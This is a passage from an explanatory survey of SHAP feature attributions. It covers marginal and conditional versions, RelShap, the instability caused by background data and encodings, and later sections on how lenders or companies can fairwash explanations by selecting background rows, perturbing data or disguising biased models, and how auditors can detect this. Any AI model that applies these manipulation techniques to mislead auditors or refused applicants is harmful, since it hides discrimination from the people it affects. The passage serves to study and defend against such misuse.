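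Analysts cannot reliably get conditional SHAP values by running TreeSHAP without a background dataset, which makes it use branch weighting. Aas and colleagues warn that the resulting values can be highly inaccurate when features are dependent. On the drug survey, Frye and colleagues found that these values roughly tracked the marginal values instead of the conditional ones.

### Letting the purpose decide

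Chen and colleagues, who include Lundberg, argue that the right version depends on the question. Marginal SHAP is "true to the model" and suits questions about a particular model, while conditional SHAP is "true to the data" and suits questions about the world that the model is only a tool for answering.

Their first test used a default model fitted to loans from Lending Club. For each applicant, they ranked the features by marginal and by conditional attribution, then followed each ranking to replace up to ten features with their averages. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because setting a feature to its average in a linear model (here, logistic regression measured in log-odds) changes the output by exactly the feature's marginal attribution. The test also assumes that an applicant can change one feature without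 changing the others, but someone who takes a better-paid job may change her income, debt ratio and length of employment together.

The second test was to find which genes determine how a cancer responds to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. If the lasso drops a gene that affects the response and keeps a correlated one that doesn't, marginal SHAP gives the dropped gene no credit. Conditional SHAP spreads the credit across the group, and in this test it found more of the 40 genes.

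An elastic net, another linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features, achieved similar results with marginal SHAP. Fitting and tuning it took seconds, whereas the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop, so for this use it was faster to change the model than to change the explanation.

Frye and colleagues give a reason why conditional values carry information about the world. If a model predicts the true probability of an outcome, the conditional v(S) is the true probability given only the features in S, so each attribution measures what a feature reveals about the outcome. They checked this on the drug survey by training a separate model for each of the 1,024 subsets of features and dividing the accuracy among the features. The result agreed with conditional SHAP for the single original model.

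The purpose of an explanation is a good guide to whether to use marginal or conditional values, but some purposes may require both. A customer whose application was refused mostly needs marginal values, since she wants to know what the bank's model did with it. A regulator investigating discrimination may need conditional values as well. Anyone using conditional SHAP must also choose which features to include in the explanation. Chen and colleagues explained a mortality model that used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index, which the model did not use, to the explanation, it received credit and the other features' shares fell.

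### The objection to both versions

Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. Marginal values depend on outputs for unrealistic rows, while conditional values depend on extra modelling and on an arbitrary list of features. They show the second problem with a duplicated feature. Suppose the loan dataset records both monthly and annual income. The second record adds no information, so the coalitions' conditional values don't change, but the orderings now contain three features instead of two. The attribution of late payments falls from 0.3625 to 0.325, and the two income features get 0.075 each, which raises income's total from 0.1125 to 0.15. If the duplicate were a perfect substitute for a sensitive feature, two audits of the same model could report different figures for that feature, depending on whether they included the duplicate.

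Grouping duplicate features before the calculation solves the problem for exact duplicates, but most correlated features are only partly redundant, so someone must decide which ones to group. Kumar and colleagues also discuss using only orderings that place causes before their effects. A duplicate caused by the original feature would then get no credit, but the analyst may not know which features cause which.

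Another objection from Kumar and colleagues applies even to independent features, for which the two versions agree. If f = x₁x₂ and both features average zero, the prediction at (1, 10) is 10 and SHAP gives each feature 5, as it also does at (2, 5). Knowing only one feature leaves the expected output at zero, so whichever feature is added second gets the full 10, and averaging over the two orderings gives each feature half. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the attributions reveal little about what would happen if a feature changed. They make the same point with f = 2 − (x − 1)² and a standard normal x. Someone with x = 1 gets an attribution of +2, but raising x would lower the score.

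These examples show that SHAP does not measure importance in a general sense. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and a stated comparison. For a product of two factors, an equal split is reasonable when neither factor has any effect on average without the other. Kumar and colleagues allow that the values have a clear interpretation in some narrow settings. Chen and colleagues, replying to an early version of the Kumar paper, say that each value function is meaningful in its proper context. The two positions are closer than they sound, though Kumar and colleagues are right that a customer who wants to know what to change needs a different calculation.

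### Excluding only the impossible

*RelShap*, from August 2026, tries to avoid impossible rows without estimating a full conditional distribution. It uses the strict rules of the databases that many datasets come from. For example, one column may completely determine another, as a date of birth determines an age. These rules are usually no longer visible once an analyst merges several tables into one for training. The method recovers them from the database's design, the query that merged the tables, and the data, and a user can inspect the list. SHAP then runs as usual, except that a completed row must obey the rules.

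The paper's example is a rejected loan applicant whose record lists an age of 35 and a life stage of "middle". KernelSHAP may combine the age of 35 with the life stage "older" from another row. Under *RelShap*, fixing the age at 35 also fixes the life stage at "middle". Life stage has the largest attribution under KernelSHAP, about 0.23, but exactly zero under *RelShap*, where age ranks first. An optional mode traces the age back to the original tables. If only one applicant is 35, this mode also fills in that applicant's employment and transactions.

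A controlled test used a model that depends only on age when age and life stage match. When they conflict, which never happens in a real row, the model adds an arbitrary amount that depends on life stage.

| Method | Share of coalitions that break the rule |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 31.8% |
| Estimated manifold | 5.1% |
| Conditional SHAP | 4.8% |
| RelShap | 0% |

The estimated-manifold method, from *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), keeps marginal filling but restricts it to a region that resembles the data. As the arbitrary amount grew, KernelSHAP ranked life stage above age increasingly often. The conditional and manifold methods were steadier but still ranked life stage first in a substantial fraction of cases. *RelShap* always put age first, as expected, because the test was built around the rule it enforces. The failures of the conditional and manifold methods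 are more informative because they show that an estimated distribution can allow rows that a simple rule would exclude.

In tests on nine datasets, many of the coalitions in ordinary SHAP calculations broke rules by which some columns determine another. Across the datasets with no other types of rule, an average of between 64% and 74% of coalitions broke at least one. Enforcing these rules changed roughly one of the three top-ranked features on average. Some of the rules may be accidental, because the software finds them by looking for single columns or pairs that determine another column in the available data. If no two applicants in a small dataset share both an age and an exact loan amount, for example, those two columns will appear to determine everything else. The paper acknowledges that false rules would carry over into the explanations, and the method relies on users to remove them.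 The paper did not test whether people find the new explanations better.

Rules of this kind also don't capture ordinary correlation. In the example with f = x₁ and a correlation of 0.8, no combination is impossible, so *RelShap* falls back on marginal filling and returns (1, 0). It would also allow a 19-year-old with a surgeon's salary, unless the database had a rule against it. Features the model doesn't use can still receive some credit. By the paper's definition, a known life stage limits the ages that can be filled in, so life stage can receive credit even when the model uses only age.

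## How much do ordinary data choices move a SHAP explanation?

Most analysts who change a SHAP explanation do so unintentionally. They draw 100 background rows at random, summarise the data to save time, or receive a table in which a colleague has already grouped ages into bands. Such choices can add noise to the attributions that the whole background distribution would give. They can also change the distribution, and therefore the attributions being estimated.

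### Noise and a change of target

The two-feature credit score from earlier illustrates both effects. Against a population of 20% payers and 80% defaulters, the customer's wages have a SHAP value of +8.3 and her savings −6.0. For simplicity, suppose every payer has the payers' average wages and savings, and every defaulter has the defaulters' averages.

A random background of 100 rows contains 20 payers on average, with a standard deviation of 4. The attribution of her wages is +11.7 with 16 payers and +5.0 with 24, while that of her savings moves by only about half a point either way. In about 26% of samples, there are 23 or more payers and savings have the larger attribution in absolute terms, so software that sorts features by size lists savings first. Two analysts who each draw their own 100 rows would disagree about her most important feature about 39% of the time, even with the same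 model and population.

The noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rows, so halving it takes four times as many rows. With 1,600 rows, savings would rank first in fewer than 1% of samples. But extra rows do not correct the error from sampling the wrong dataset. If the analyst draws from the rebalanced training set described earlier, a larger sample only brings the attribution of wages closer to −16.7. Repeating the calculation with new rows from that set would reveal the noise but not this error.

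In this example, the analyst could remove the noise by always drawing exactly 20 payers and 80 defaulters. Drawing 50 of each would be equally stable but would change the quantity being estimated. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) proposes a balancing strategy for neural networks used in clinical decisions. Balancing ensures that a small background includes enough patients with a rare illness, but it also compares each patient with a population in which the illness is common. The strategy also balances the cases being explained. A feature ranking for a whole dataset usually averages the sizes of the attributions over those cases, so choosing different cases can change the ranking without changing any individual explanation.

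### Rerunning the same explanation

Hwang and colleagues measured how much explanations change from one run to the next. The model gave Alice, the refused applicant described earlier, a 0.94 probability of being a bad risk. A second run of the explanation, for the same model and application, listed three entirely different features: her savings, checking account and credit history.

The study covered four tabular datasets and five types of model: decision trees, random forests, XGBoost and two neural networks. For each case, it computed five explanations with 100 background rows each and compared all ten pairs. Its main measure was the top-3 Jaccard distance. Among the features that appear in either explanation's top three, this is the share that appear in only one. The distance is 0 for identical lists, 0.5 if one feature differs, 0.8 if two differ and 1 if all three differ. The order within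 the lists does not matter.

To judge whether a distance was large, they simulated pairs of rankings by randomly shuffling a common ranking. They averaged the distance over 20,000 trials for each of three strengths of shuffling, and used the lowest average as the threshold. The table gives the results for random backgrounds and one of the neural networks, an FT-Transformer.

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Pairs of runs above the threshold |
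|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% |
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% |

The randomised threshold is easy to exceed. It is 0.298 for German Credit and below 0.5 for the other datasets, while a single changed feature gives a distance of 0.5. The percentages are therefore the shares of pairs whose top-three lists differ at all, even if only because one feature moved from third place to fourth.

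Comparing the leading feature is a stricter test and needs no threshold. The leading feature differed in 42.9% of pairs on Give Me Some Credit, but in only 4.4% on German Credit and 5.9% on Diabetes. For 67.7% of the Give Me Some Credit borrowers, the five runs did not all have the same leading feature. Alice is also an extreme case, because none of her features reached the top three in more than three of the five runs. The median applicant in the same dataset had three features that reached the top three in at least four runs.

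### Why the distance between attributions barely changed

Hwang and colleagues also computed the Euclidean distance between explanations, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their attributions. By this measure, the share of pairs above the threshold rounded to 0% for every dataset and model.

This threshold comes from dividing a total attribution of 0.4 among the features at random. For ten features, it is about 0.125 under the study's formula. On Give Me Some Credit, explanations with 100 random background rows were on average 0.006 to 0.010 away from explanations that used the whole training set, depending on the model. The threshold is more than ten times these average distances. Rankings can change at much smaller distances than the threshold. If two features have attributions of 0.020 and 0.019, lowering the first by 0.001 and raising the second by 0.001 swaps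 them, at a Euclidean distance of about 0.0014.

Much of the contrast between 0% and 49% thus comes from the thresholds, since almost nothing exceeds one and any change in the top three exceeds the other. Both measures are still informative. The small distances should reassure someone who only needs to know roughly how much each feature contributed. A bank that sends its customers a short list of main reasons has more cause to worry about the changing ranks.

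Explanations were generally more stable when the predicted probability was close to 0 or 1, but on Give Me Some Credit, confident predictions sometimes had less stable explanations than uncertain ones. A likely reason is that only 6.7% of the borrowers in that dataset became seriously delinquent, so a confident prediction of repayment is close to the average prediction. SHAP then has only a small difference to divide among ten features, and small attributions can easily change rank.

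### How much of the variation comes from the background?

KernelSHAP can also sample coalitions at random, and the study's random seed did not control that sampling. Hwang and colleagues therefore do not attribute all the variation between runs to the background rows.

This caution matters most for German Credit. Its 16 features have 65,536 coalitions, and KernelSHAP evaluated at most 1,024 of them. The other three datasets have ten features or fewer, so the study's budget covered every coalition, and the background rows are the obvious source of variation. Runs that used the whole training set as background support this. The disagreement on Diabetes rounded to zero, but on German Credit, 9% to 13% of pairs for the neural networks still had different top-three lists with most of the sampling methods, even though every run used the same 790 rows. The 42.9% for Give Me Some Credit is therefore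 much better evidence about background sampling than Alice's two explanations.

The two sources are harder to separate when there are many features. In a further test on heart-rhythm data with 278 features, the leading feature differed in 34% to 38% of pairs of runs. KernelSHAP kept only ten features per explanation, and on average only about a third of the features kept by either run in a pair were kept by both.

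The researchers also retrained each model with different random seeds while keeping the explainer's settings fixed. Retraining generally changed the explanations more than rerunning the explainer did on the two small datasets, and less on the two large ones. A bank with a few hundred past loans may therefore gain more from a more stable model than from a larger background. Conditional SHAP also varied between runs, with its top feature on Diabetes differing in 5% to 6% of pairs, compared with 7% to 9% for marginal SHAP.

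### More rows or better-chosen rows

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) noted in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* that SHAP's documentation suggested a background of 100 random rows, while published studies used various other sizes. In a pilot experiment with neural networks, they found that the attributions and feature rankings fluctuated when the background was small. According to Hwang and colleagues, the 2022 study's results became more stable as the background grew from 100 to 1,000 rows, but the larger backgrounds required more computation.

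The newer study tested sizes from 25 to 1,600 rows. With 25 rows, up to 32% of pairs on ACS Income disagreed even by the lenient Euclidean measure, depending on how the rows were chosen, but with 50 rows fewer than 1% did. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with different top-three lists fell from 49% with 100 rows to 19% with 1,600. The improvement was not steady at every size in between. Using 16 times as many rows also requires 16 times as many model runs. If computing time grows in proportion, the calculation for 9,000 borrowers that took 24 hours with 100 rows would take about 16 days with 1,600.

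Explanations based on a k-means summary can be far from those based on all the training rows, even though the summary takes little computation and gives almost the same explanation every time. On Give Me Some Credit, their average Euclidean distance from the full-data explanations was 0.026 to 0.051, roughly three to eight times as large as for random rows. With a decision tree, 89% of the k-means explanations had a different list of top three features from the full-data explanation, compared with 6% of those based on random rows.

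Replacing background rows with k-means cluster centres changes what SHAP estimates, because running the model on averaged rows differs from averaging the model's outputs. Suppose a model gives a score of 1 to anyone with an income below 15 and 0 to everyone else. Two background applicants with incomes of 10 and 30 have an average score of 0.5, but their cluster centre, at 20, has a score of 0. Linear models avoid this problem because only the means matter for them, and weighted cluster centres preserve the means. With other models, the change is easy to miss because the results agree closely between runs.

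The decision-tree figures are the safest evidence for this. For some of the neural networks, the full-data and sampled explanations added up to different predictions, with a gap of up to 0.216 on Give Me Some Credit. Something other than the background data must therefore have differed between those runs.

*Efficient and accurate explanation estimation with distribution compression* (2025), by Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, introduced compress then explain. This method still estimates the full-data explanation, but uses a small set of rows whose distribution closely matches that of the full dataset. In tests by Hwang and colleagues on Give Me Some Credit, it reduced disagreement about the leading feature from 42.9% of pairs with random rows to 32.0%. On German Credit and Diabetes, however, disagreement was slightly higher than with random rows. With the decision tree on Give Me Some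 Credit, 16% of the compressed explanations had a different top three from the full-data result, compared with 6% for random rows. Compression may still be worthwhile when each model run takes a lot of computation, but these results do not justify relying on one compressed background of 100 rows.

*RelShap* is cited earlier for the claim that the choice between the training set and the full dataset hardly matters when their distributions agree. That is true of the target, but noise can still change the explanation. All the runs on Give Me Some Credit drew their rows from the same training set, and therefore from the same distribution, yet the leading feature differed in more than two-fifths of pairs of runs. For an analyst limited to 100 rows, the small sample is a bigger concern than which of the two datasets the rows come from.

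### Splitting a feature into columns

Analysts also must decide how to represent each feature. Many models cannot use a categorical feature such as occupation directly, so analysts often replace it with a yes-or-no column for each category (one-hot encoding). If SHAP treats these columns as separate features, it produces a separate attribution for each.

Encoding a category as one column per value can make a SHAP explanation confusing. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a non-smoker whose low predicted risk of lung cancer gets one contribution from "smoker = no" being 1 and another from "smoker = yes" being 0. Marginal SHAP can also combine columns from two people into an impossible person, such as one with a 1 in both the male and the female column.

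Adding up the attributions of the one-hot columns gives a total for the original feature. If the model has interactions, this total may not equal the attribution the feature would get as a single player, because splitting a feature changes the coalitions. It is cleaner to have SHAP fill in values of the original categorical feature and to do the one-hot encoding in the model's own preprocessing.

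### Grouping ages and racial categories

Grouping a feature's values has a more direct effect. It gives more background rows the same value as the case being explained, and the feature gets zero attribution against those rows. Hwang, Bell and colleagues describe four loan applicants aged 30, 40, 40 and 50. If all four are the background for explaining the youngest applicant's refusal, three of them differ from her in age. After the lender groups ages into "below 50" and "50 and above", only one differs.

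They found a similar effect for one person in census data from Virginia. Age ranked first in the original explanation but fell to fifth after they divided it into 12 bands of equal width and replaced each age with the median of its band, even though the model stayed the same. The change in age's attribution is less certain, because the figure's caption gives 0.99 before and 0.37 after, but the text gives −0.59 for the first value.

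The broader experiments used XGBoost to predict income and public health insurance coverage. Grouping ages changed age's importance rank by as many as 20 places for some people. When age had been a person's most important feature, it often fell three to five places. The income data have only eight features, but a 20-place change is possible because one-hot encoding adds many columns to the ranking.

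Separating one racial group from everyone else lowered the average importance of race in every version tested. Merging White people with either Black or Asian people into one group could reduce it to nearly zero.

In these experiments on ordinary encoding choices, Hwang, Bell and colleagues retrained the model each time, so the results do not separate an encoding's effect on the SHAP explanation from its effect on the model. A model that receives White and Black people as one category cannot use the distinction between them. An attribution near zero may then describe the retrained model correctly, but it is not a finding about the original model. The researchers also report tests with a fixed model, in which they chose the groups deliberately to hide a sensitive feature.

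### Changing the encoding but not the model

Patel (2026) tests accidental changes more cleanly in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*. He trained a random forest on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Without changing the model, he then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band before passing it to the model. He used three, five or ten bands, which either had equal widths or held roughly equal numbers of people (quantile bands). Three equal-width bands changed every age under about 41 to 29.2, and three quantile bands changed an age of 45 to 67.

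Patel explained predictions for 120 people and compared the change in the age attribution with the noise from rerunning KernelSHAP on the original ages with different random seeds. In the last column, a change is large if it exceeds 95% of the changes from these reruns.

| Age bands | Median change in age attribution | Multiple of noise level | Predicted class changed | Large change, same predicted class |
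|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 equal-width | 0.0215 | 59 | 5.8% | 94% |
| 5 equal-width | 0.0033 | 9 | 1.7% | 73% |
| 10 equal-width | 0.0012 | 3.4 | 0.8% | 52% |
| 3 quantile | 0.0062 | 17 | 1.7% | 90% |
| 5 quantile | 0.0036 | 10 | 3.3% | 85% |
| 10 quantile | 0.0009 | 2.4 | 0.8% | 45% |

A model's explanations can change with the encoding even when its decisions are stable, so checking the decisions is not enough. But expressing the changes as multiples makes some of them seem larger than they are. The attributions are in units of probability, so the median change with ten quantile bands is less than a tenth of a percentage point.

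The noise level may also be too low. Patel used 40 training rows as background and describes the reruns as drawing new coalitions, so the noise level apparently leaves out the effect of drawing different rows. With only 40 rows, that effect could easily exceed the smaller changes in the table. The change of 0.0215 with three equal-width bands is more likely to exceed a noise level that includes this effect.

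Patel also proves that KernelSHAP gives exactly the same result whether ages are banded as a step in front of the unchanged model or banded beforehand in both the case and the background. The results match because KernelSHAP takes each age whole from either the case or a background row. Banding therefore changes what is being explained, and it can change both the prediction and the average it is compared with. Some of the change in the attributions is then required, because they must add up to the new difference between the prediction and the average.

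Patel ran the same comparison with LIME, which makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs the model on them and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. LIME's age coefficient changed by more than its noise level in only two of the six versions, both with three bands. This does not make LIME more reliable, because its reruns varied about five times as much as KernelSHAP's after adjusting for the different units, which could hide a real effect. A change in the prediction can also shift the intercept of LIME's linear model and leave the age coefficient unchanged.

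The feature rankings hardly moved in Patel's experiment. The typical person had the same top three features in every version, although age moved by at least one place for 80% of people when it was grouped into three equal-width bands. Hwang, Bell and colleagues found shifts of up to 20 places, but those were the largest individual changes, whereas Patel reports medians. He also kept each categorical variable as a single feature, which left 12 features to rank instead of 106 columns.

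Retraining probably accounts for some of the remaining difference. When Patel trained a second forest on ages in five quantile bands, age's share of the total attribution changed about twice as much as it had with the original model. Anyone comparing explanations before and after a change of encoding should therefore first check whether the model was the same.

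## How can someone use the choice of data to mislead?

Someone who wants a particular SHAP explanation can deliberately make the same data choices that other analysts make by accident. They can do this without changing the model or the prediction, and the attributions can still be correct for the rows used to compute them.

### Who might do this, and why

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, where everyone wants the same thing from an explanation, from adversarial ones, where interests conflict. A developer looking for errors in her own model gains nothing from a flattering explanation. A bank that has refused someone a loan might, because the applicant could use the explanation to challenge the decision as discriminatory. The bank usually produces the explanation itself, and it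 may never deal with the applicant again, which would remove one incentive to be honest.

Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, list three motives for manipulating explanations: avoiding liability, promoting a belief and increasing profit. The most studied example is fairwashing, making a model look fair when it may not be. To illustrate the second motive, they imagine an organisation that wants stricter rules for immigrants and has a model that predicts successful integration. The organisation could present language skills as the main factor and leave out government support.

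| Who explains | What they control | What the other side sees |
|---|---|---|
| Company facing a fairness audit | The model, the full dataset, its encoding and often the sample given to the auditor | Predictions, the sample, and the model's output for chosen inputs |
| Lender explaining a refusal | All of the above, plus the choice of reference population | The decision and perhaps a few reasons |
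| Researcher defending a finding | Which rows to keep, how to clean and encode them, and the model | Published figures, sometimes with data and code |

In the audit scenario from Laberge and colleagues, the company keeps its dataset private and supplies only a sample of rows from each group. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) also studies audits in which the company chooses the sample. It connects the motive for misleading auditors to compliance rules such as the European Union's AI Act, which sets strict requirements for high-risk systems.

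A customer who has been refused sees much less than an auditor. According to Bordt and colleagues, guidance on European data-protection law asked companies to find "simple ways" to convey the reasons for a decision, but did not require them to disclose the full algorithm. A customer who receives three reasons may not know that a background dataset exists.

Bordt and colleagues count scientific research as cooperative, but *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023), a survey of more than 50 papers, includes scientific discovery among the activities that manipulated explanations can mislead. Both views are reasonable, because a researcher exploring a dataset has little reason to fool herself but may have reason to mislead critics who question a result she has published.

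Goethals and colleagues point out that the person who explains a model may have no authority to change the model or the underlying data. A contractor who only runs the explanation software can still influence the result if the contract does not specify which background rows to use.

### Choosing the comparisons

A marginal attribution averages comparisons with individual background rows, so whoever picks the rows influences the average. Using only real rows limits how far they can move it, because an average cannot lie outside the range of the values in it. In the credit example, the attribution for the customer's wages is −58.3 against payers and +25.0 against defaulters. If everyone in each group has that group's average finances, a mixture of the two groups can produce any attribution between those two figures, but none outside them.

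A lender that compared her only with defaulters could truthfully say that her wages counted in her favour and her savings against her. She might then try to save more. To reach the approval threshold of 120 assumed earlier, she would need either about 45 more units of savings or 18 more units of wages.

Someone who alters the values is no longer limited to what real rows allow. Lowering every wage in the background by 10 units would raise the attribution of her wages by 16.7, although the rows would no longer describe real customers. Grouping values, as in the earlier age-band examples, can also reduce an attribution and is harder to notice.

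By the same reasoning, a company can hide a model's use of a sensitive feature by selecting background rows from people in the same group. Suppose a model subtracts 10 points from every woman's score, whatever her other features. A woman's sex gets an attribution of −5 if half the background rows are women, but only −1 if 90% are. An auditor can prevent this by comparing women only with men, since sex then gets −10 whichever men the company supplies.

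That protection weakens if the model has interactions. Suppose the model subtracts the 10 points only from women with low incomes. When SHAP compares a low-income woman with a low-income man, it assigns −10 to her sex. When it compares her with a high-income man, it assigns only −5 to her sex, because it splits the penalty equally between her sex and her income. The company could therefore halve the apparent effect of sex by supplying only high-income men as the background, without changing the model or including any women.

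Someone can also draw several properly random samples of the data and report only the result they prefer. Goethals and colleagues describe explanation providers who rerun a method with a random component until they get an explanation they like. In the credit example with 100 random rows, savings outrank wages in about 26% of samples, so a lender that preferred to list savings first would need about four attempts on average. The lender could plausibly excuse the result as the ordinary variation between runs that Hwang and colleagues measured.

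### Changing the values or selecting the rows

Baniecki and Biecek (2022), in *Manipulating SHAP via Adversarial Data Perturbations (Student Abstract)*, showed that altering tabular data can change SHAP results for prediction tasks in healthcare and finance. Their method, which they also suggest using to check whether an explanation is stable, works with any type of model. According to the 2023 survey, this work used the Heart and Apartments datasets, and the attack affected both explanations of single cases and summaries for a whole dataset.

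The 2022 publication is only a two-page abstract. Laberge and colleagues note that its method ignores correlations between features, so it can create unrealistic rows. When they tried the method in their audit scenario, the auditor's checks consistently detected it. The 2022 result shows that altered data can change an explanation, but not that a careful auditor would accept the data.

Laberge and colleagues instead left every value unchanged and chose which real rows to use. They tried 46 times to reduce how much of the gap between two groups' average predictions SHAP attributes to a sensitive feature.

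| Dataset | Sensitive feature | Median reduction in its attribution |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending by defendants in Florida) | Race | About 90% |
| Marketing (customers of a Portuguese bank) | Age | About 90% |
| Adult Income (US census) | Sex | About 50% |
| Communities and Crime (US communities) | Share of white residents | About 50% |

In one example from the census data, sex had the most negative attribution before the selection and ranked sixth afterwards. The selection did not remove the gap between men and women, so SHAP attributed more of it to other features. The auditor could reproduce the misleading figures by running the standard software on the supplied rows, so reproducing them shows only that they were calculated correctly. The auditor's statistical checks in the study did not detect the selection either.

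How much these reductions matter depends on the size of the original attribution and on what the auditor would tolerate. A 90% reduction could make a large attribution look negligible. A 50% reduction leaves half of it visible, so an auditor who objects to any substantial direct use of sex could still object. At least one attempt on the census and communities datasets reached 90%, but Laberge and colleagues acknowledge that luck plays a part. The attempts covered many separately trained models, so a company with only one model to defend could not count on getting the best result.

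Repeatedly drawing random rows and keeping the most favourable sample worked less well, because a group-level attribution averages many comparisons and so stays close to its value for the whole population. Sampling noise is therefore unlikely to explain a very large reduction at group level, though it can easily change the order of two similar attributions in a single customer's explanation.

The study has other limits. The main method hides one sensitive feature at a time, and the results for hiding several at once are only preliminary. The method applies to marginal SHAP, and the researchers leave conditional SHAP to future work. They attacked neural networks on only two of the four datasets because the exact calculation took too long on data with more features. The percentages describe gaps between groups, so they don't apply to the explanation of one person's refusal.

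### Changing the model instead

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, changed the model rather than the data. They showed that a model can discriminate against real people but behave harmlessly on the unrealistic rows that marginal SHAP creates. SHAP's explanations then reflect much of this harmless behaviour. A better reference population would not necessarily help, because SHAP would still mix rows from that population with the case being explained.

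They started with models that made decisions purely on race or sex. The table gives the results when the disguised model used one harmless feature as a decoy. The last column shows how often the disguised model's prediction matched the original biased model's on cases held back for testing.

| Dataset | Cases in which SHAP no longer ranked the sensitive feature first | Agreement with the biased model |
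|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 85% | 80% |
| COMPAS | 84% | 91% |

The disguise hid the bias best on the communities data, where the disguised model reproduced the biased decisions least often. SHAP never ranked the sensitive feature first, but a quarter of the predictions differed from those of the biased model. With only three datasets, this pattern may be a coincidence, but the changed predictions do show that hiding bias in this way can change real decisions. Selecting background rows doesn't change the model's predictions.

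With two decoy features, the success rate fell to 67% on COMPAS and 71% on the communities data. Slack and colleagues explain that SHAP divides the whole difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features, which tends to spread credit over several of them when none stands out. They write in their introduction that the explanations did not flag the sensitive feature as important for any test case. These SHAP results contradict that claim, which fits their LIME results better because LIME was easier to fool.

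The 2023 survey sorts attacks by whether they change the data, the model or both. It classes the Slack study as an adversarial model and the two data studies as data poisoning, a term that more often refers to corrupting training data. The survey matches five proposed defences to the Slack attack but lists data poisoning among the attacks that existing work did not clearly address. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) still counts deliberate manipulation among the most significant findings in research on fair explanations.

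### How realistic are these scenarios?

The attack by selection assumes that the company knows the full dataset, can run SHAP on it in advance and decides which rows the auditor receives. A company would normally meet the first two conditions. The third depends on the auditor, who might accept the company's sample for privacy reasons or insist on a different arrangement.

A lender needs much less to mislead a customer, who has no rows of data to inspect. Simply changing the reference population could be enough, without any special method. None of the three studies tests this situation. Their experiments concentrate on the harder task of hiding something from a person who can examine the data or the model, so their success rates are weak evidence of how easily a lender could mislead a customer.

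None of these works documents a real case of a company, lender or researcher misleading someone in this way. Baniecki and Biecek's survey calls for a catalogue of actual harms and near misses from explanation methods, similar to existing records of AI incidents. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that manipulation is rare, because a successful manipulation would look like an ordinary explanation and few outsiders could check it. The experiments cannot show how common the practice is either.

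### Telling a misleading choice from a legitimate one

Bordt and colleagues give a small example with two groups of people, such as men and women applying for credit. When they explain one person's decision using that person's own group as the background data, nearly all the attribution goes to one feature, but when they use the whole dataset, most of it goes to another. Either background could be reasonable, and SHAP is computed correctly for both. They conclude that there is no objective reason to prefer either explanation, and that judges and regulators will struggle to decide whether an explanation is acceptable.

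Goethals and colleagues are concerned with a provider who picks an explanation for its own benefit while knowing that another might serve the recipient better. They exclude explanations that are unhelpful because the provider doesn't know what the recipient needs. This is a sensible test of blame, but an outsider can seldom apply it, because a careless choice can produce the same background rows as a deliberate one, and the same harm to the customer. A provider can also have good motives, such as avoiding explanations that reinforce a stereotype, though Goethals and colleagues doubt that an unregulated company should make that decision.

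A more practical test is to compare the rows with what the provider says about them. If a company supplies rows for carefully selected men and calls them a random sample of all men, that statement is false, even if the SHAP calculation is accurate. The company can't defend itself by arguing that no background is uniquely correct, because the auditor had already specified the population. Bordt and colleagues are right that a bare list of attributions is hard to contest, but a provider that names a population has made a factual claim that others can dispute.

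An explanation can mislead without any false statement if it doesn't say which population was used for comparison. A customer who asks why the bank refused her will probably assume a comparison with people it accepted. If the bank compares her with defaulters without saying so and tells her that her wages were a strength, she will misunderstand a correct number. The same comparison would be legitimate for the bank's risk department when it reviews a missed default. Whether the attributions mislead therefore depends on which comparison the reader thinks they describe.

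Another warning sign is that different people are compared with different data. Goethals and colleagues describe a provider that gives a favoured group easy, practical advice and gives others advice they cannot follow. A lender could do something similar with SHAP by comparing men with accepted applicants and women with defaulters. Comparing each patient with healthy people of the same age also uses different backgrounds, but the rule is the same for everyone and has a medical reason.

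Misuse is hardest to establish when a provider openly states its reference population but chose it for the result. A bank that compares women only with other women, as in the earlier example, can truthfully say that this comparison suits financial advice. If the bank shows an auditor the resulting SHAP value of zero for sex, the auditor can see from the stated population why the zero doesn't show whether the model uses sex. If the bank uses the explanation only to give advice, its motive may be impossible to establish from the explanation alone.

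## How can an auditor detect or prevent a misleading choice of data?

An auditor can check whether background rows represent the population a company named without knowing the company's motive. For example, the auditor can compare each column of the supplied rows with trusted figures, such as the share of women or the distribution of incomes. But SHAP also depends on how the columns vary together, so rows that pass this check can still give a very different explanation from the one representative rows would give.

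### Matching columns with different explanations

Consider the model f = x₁x₂, where each feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability. For the case x = (1, 1), the model predicts 1. The two features are independent in one background dataset and always equal in another. Each feature on its own has the same distribution in both datasets.

| Known features | v, independent features | v, features always equal |
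|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| x₁ | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Only the first row differs. When the features are always equal, their product is 1 in every background row, so the average prediction is 1.

Independent: φ₁ = φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 0.5

Always equal: φ₁ = φ₂ = ½(0 − 1) + ½(1 − 0) = 0

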